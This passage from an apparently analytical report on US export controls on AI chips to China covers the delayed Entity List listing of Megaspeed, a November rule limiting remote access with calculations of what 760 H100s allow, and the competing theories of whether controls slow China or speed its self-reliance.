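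- In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials inspected the company in person and interviewed its chief executive.
- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

BIS filed the listing of Megaspeed and the six other companies on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection. The companies can't receive any item subject to the export regulations without a licence, which BIS refuses by default.

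The committee acted on the "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. BIS did not state that any diversion had been proved, and Bot Mutiny found no report of criminal charges against Megaspeed (*Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). One of the seven companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which says it will fight the listing and that Apex never diverted restricted chips (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*, 2026).

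The committee needed to find only a significant risk, so a lack of evidence is unlikely to explain the whole delay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly said that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, and added that he understood both sides, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Rhodium Group cites reports that Commerce paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The two departments' statement, issued partly to correct what they called inaccurate reporting, doesn't mention a pause.

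There are also ordinary reasons to wait. A public listing can warn suspects in a criminal case, and Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed. But Nvidia's private list didn't bind anyone else. A server maker or a dealer with Nvidia chips in stock could lawfully have kept supplying Megaspeed, as long as the sale didn't need a licence and the seller didn't know of a violation.

Commerce's monitoring found the company in 2024, as an early-warning system should. Chung's proposal for more intelligence officers at BIS might have produced a more complete file on the company, but if Trump's explanation is correct, it probably wouldn't have led to a faster listing.

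### The remote-access rule

The November rule on remote access came out a week before the Megaspeed listing. The weakness it addressed was already known, and the House had passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler to extend export controls to remote access. The pressure on Commerce changed in November, as did the influence of Treasury and the National Security Council. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, Treasury and the Council directed and wrote the rule.

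The rule limits renting to Chinese companies and requires licences for sales of advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Lutnick determined that these countries have a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Johnson reports that data centres, chip exporters and foreign factories must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories, according to Rhodium.

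A technical team could have helped most with the renting limit itself, which equals about 760 H100s. Two calculations show what that allows:

1. DeepSeek's $5.6 million estimate for training V3 assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives 2.8 million chip-hours. On 760 H100s, the same run would take roughly 3,700 hours, or five months.
2. At 40 per cent of their rated speed with 16-bit numbers, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations.

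The limit therefore rules out the largest training runs, but a patient developer could still train a model like V3, which was near the frontier at the end of 2024. Further training of an existing model, the method that improved GLM-5.3's hacking so quickly, fits much more easily within the limit. A Chinese company could also rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected data centres. It would struggle to use them for one large run but could use them for separate experiments or to serve customers.

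Whether this limit is right depends on its purpose. BIS wrote that the rule would undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips, and the limit probably does that for the biggest models. If officials were more worried about hacking tools, they would need a much lower limit or a different kind of control.

The rule came out on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. Officials were evidently willing to impose a large new control during trade diplomacy, so the H20 affair does not show that trade bargaining always takes priority over export controls. But in November, as in April 2025, officials acted on facts that had long been available.

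### What a capability gap implies

People who agree on how far China trails in AI can still disagree about what to do, because they have different theories of how export controls work.

Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls expect AI to take over AI research soon, and they fear that a delay in tightening controls would waste the American advantage in computing power. According to Rhodium, they also argue that if AI that builds its own successors is dangerous, American developers may need to slow down to make it safe, and can do so only if China is slower too.

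Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others reply that tighter controls make China self-reliant sooner, while selling chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In May 2025, Huang called the controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years. Many of the customers Nvidia lost now use Huawei's chips, and their engineers find and report faults in Huawei's software.

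Each side has money at stake. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, and Nvidia wants to sell to them. Their arguments still have to be answered, and a measurement of the gap can't do it alone, since each side has a ready explanation for any result:

| If tests show that the gap is | Supporters of tight controls can argue | Opponents can argue |
|---|---|---|
| Steady at eight months | The controls are holding China back | Years of controls haven't increased the lead |
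| Shrinking | The government must close the loopholes quickly | Chinese developers have adapted, so the controls only cost sales |
| Growing | The controls work and should stay | The lead is safe enough to sell China older chips |

The American advantage in computing power is just as ambiguous. An opponent of controls can say that it has produced a lead of only months, and a supporter can answer that the advantage will matter more once AI does the research.

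To choose between these theories, officials would need to know what the gap would have been under a different policy. Nobody can measure that directly, but some evidence is relevant.

Huawei's chip shortage is one example. Huang's argument works best if a Chinese company that buys an Nvidia chip would otherwise have bought one from Huawei. But Huawei admits it can't meet demand. As long as it sells every chip it makes, an extra H200 adds to China's computing power without taking a sale from Huawei. That is a strong argument against large sales now, but it would weaken if Huawei began to have unsold stock, which a technical team could watch for.

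China's response to the H20 also counts against the idea that sales create dependence. When American officials offered the chip again, Chinese officials told companies to avoid it. Beijing seems to want self-reliance whether or not Washington sells. But the controls have probably made Chinese companies more willing to follow that policy and buy from Huawei, because they can no longer count on American supplies.

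The opponents' best evidence may come from software. If Chinese developers moved their main training runs to Huawei's chips soon after losing access to Nvidia's, and kept them there when Nvidia's became available again, that would suggest the controls had given Huawei a lasting benefit. DeepSeek's return to Nvidia after it failed to train on Ascend chips suggests otherwise, though Huawei's software has had time to improve since then.

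Officials could make such evidence more useful by committing in advance to how they will respond to it. Before approving another year of H200 sales, for instance, BIS could write down how many chips it expects Chinese companies to buy, what it expects to happen to Huawei's production, and which results would lead it to stop the sales. The technical team would then compare what happened with those predictions. Officials would find it harder to describe the same chip as a threat in April and obsolete in August, although the president could still overrule the result for the sake of a trade deal.
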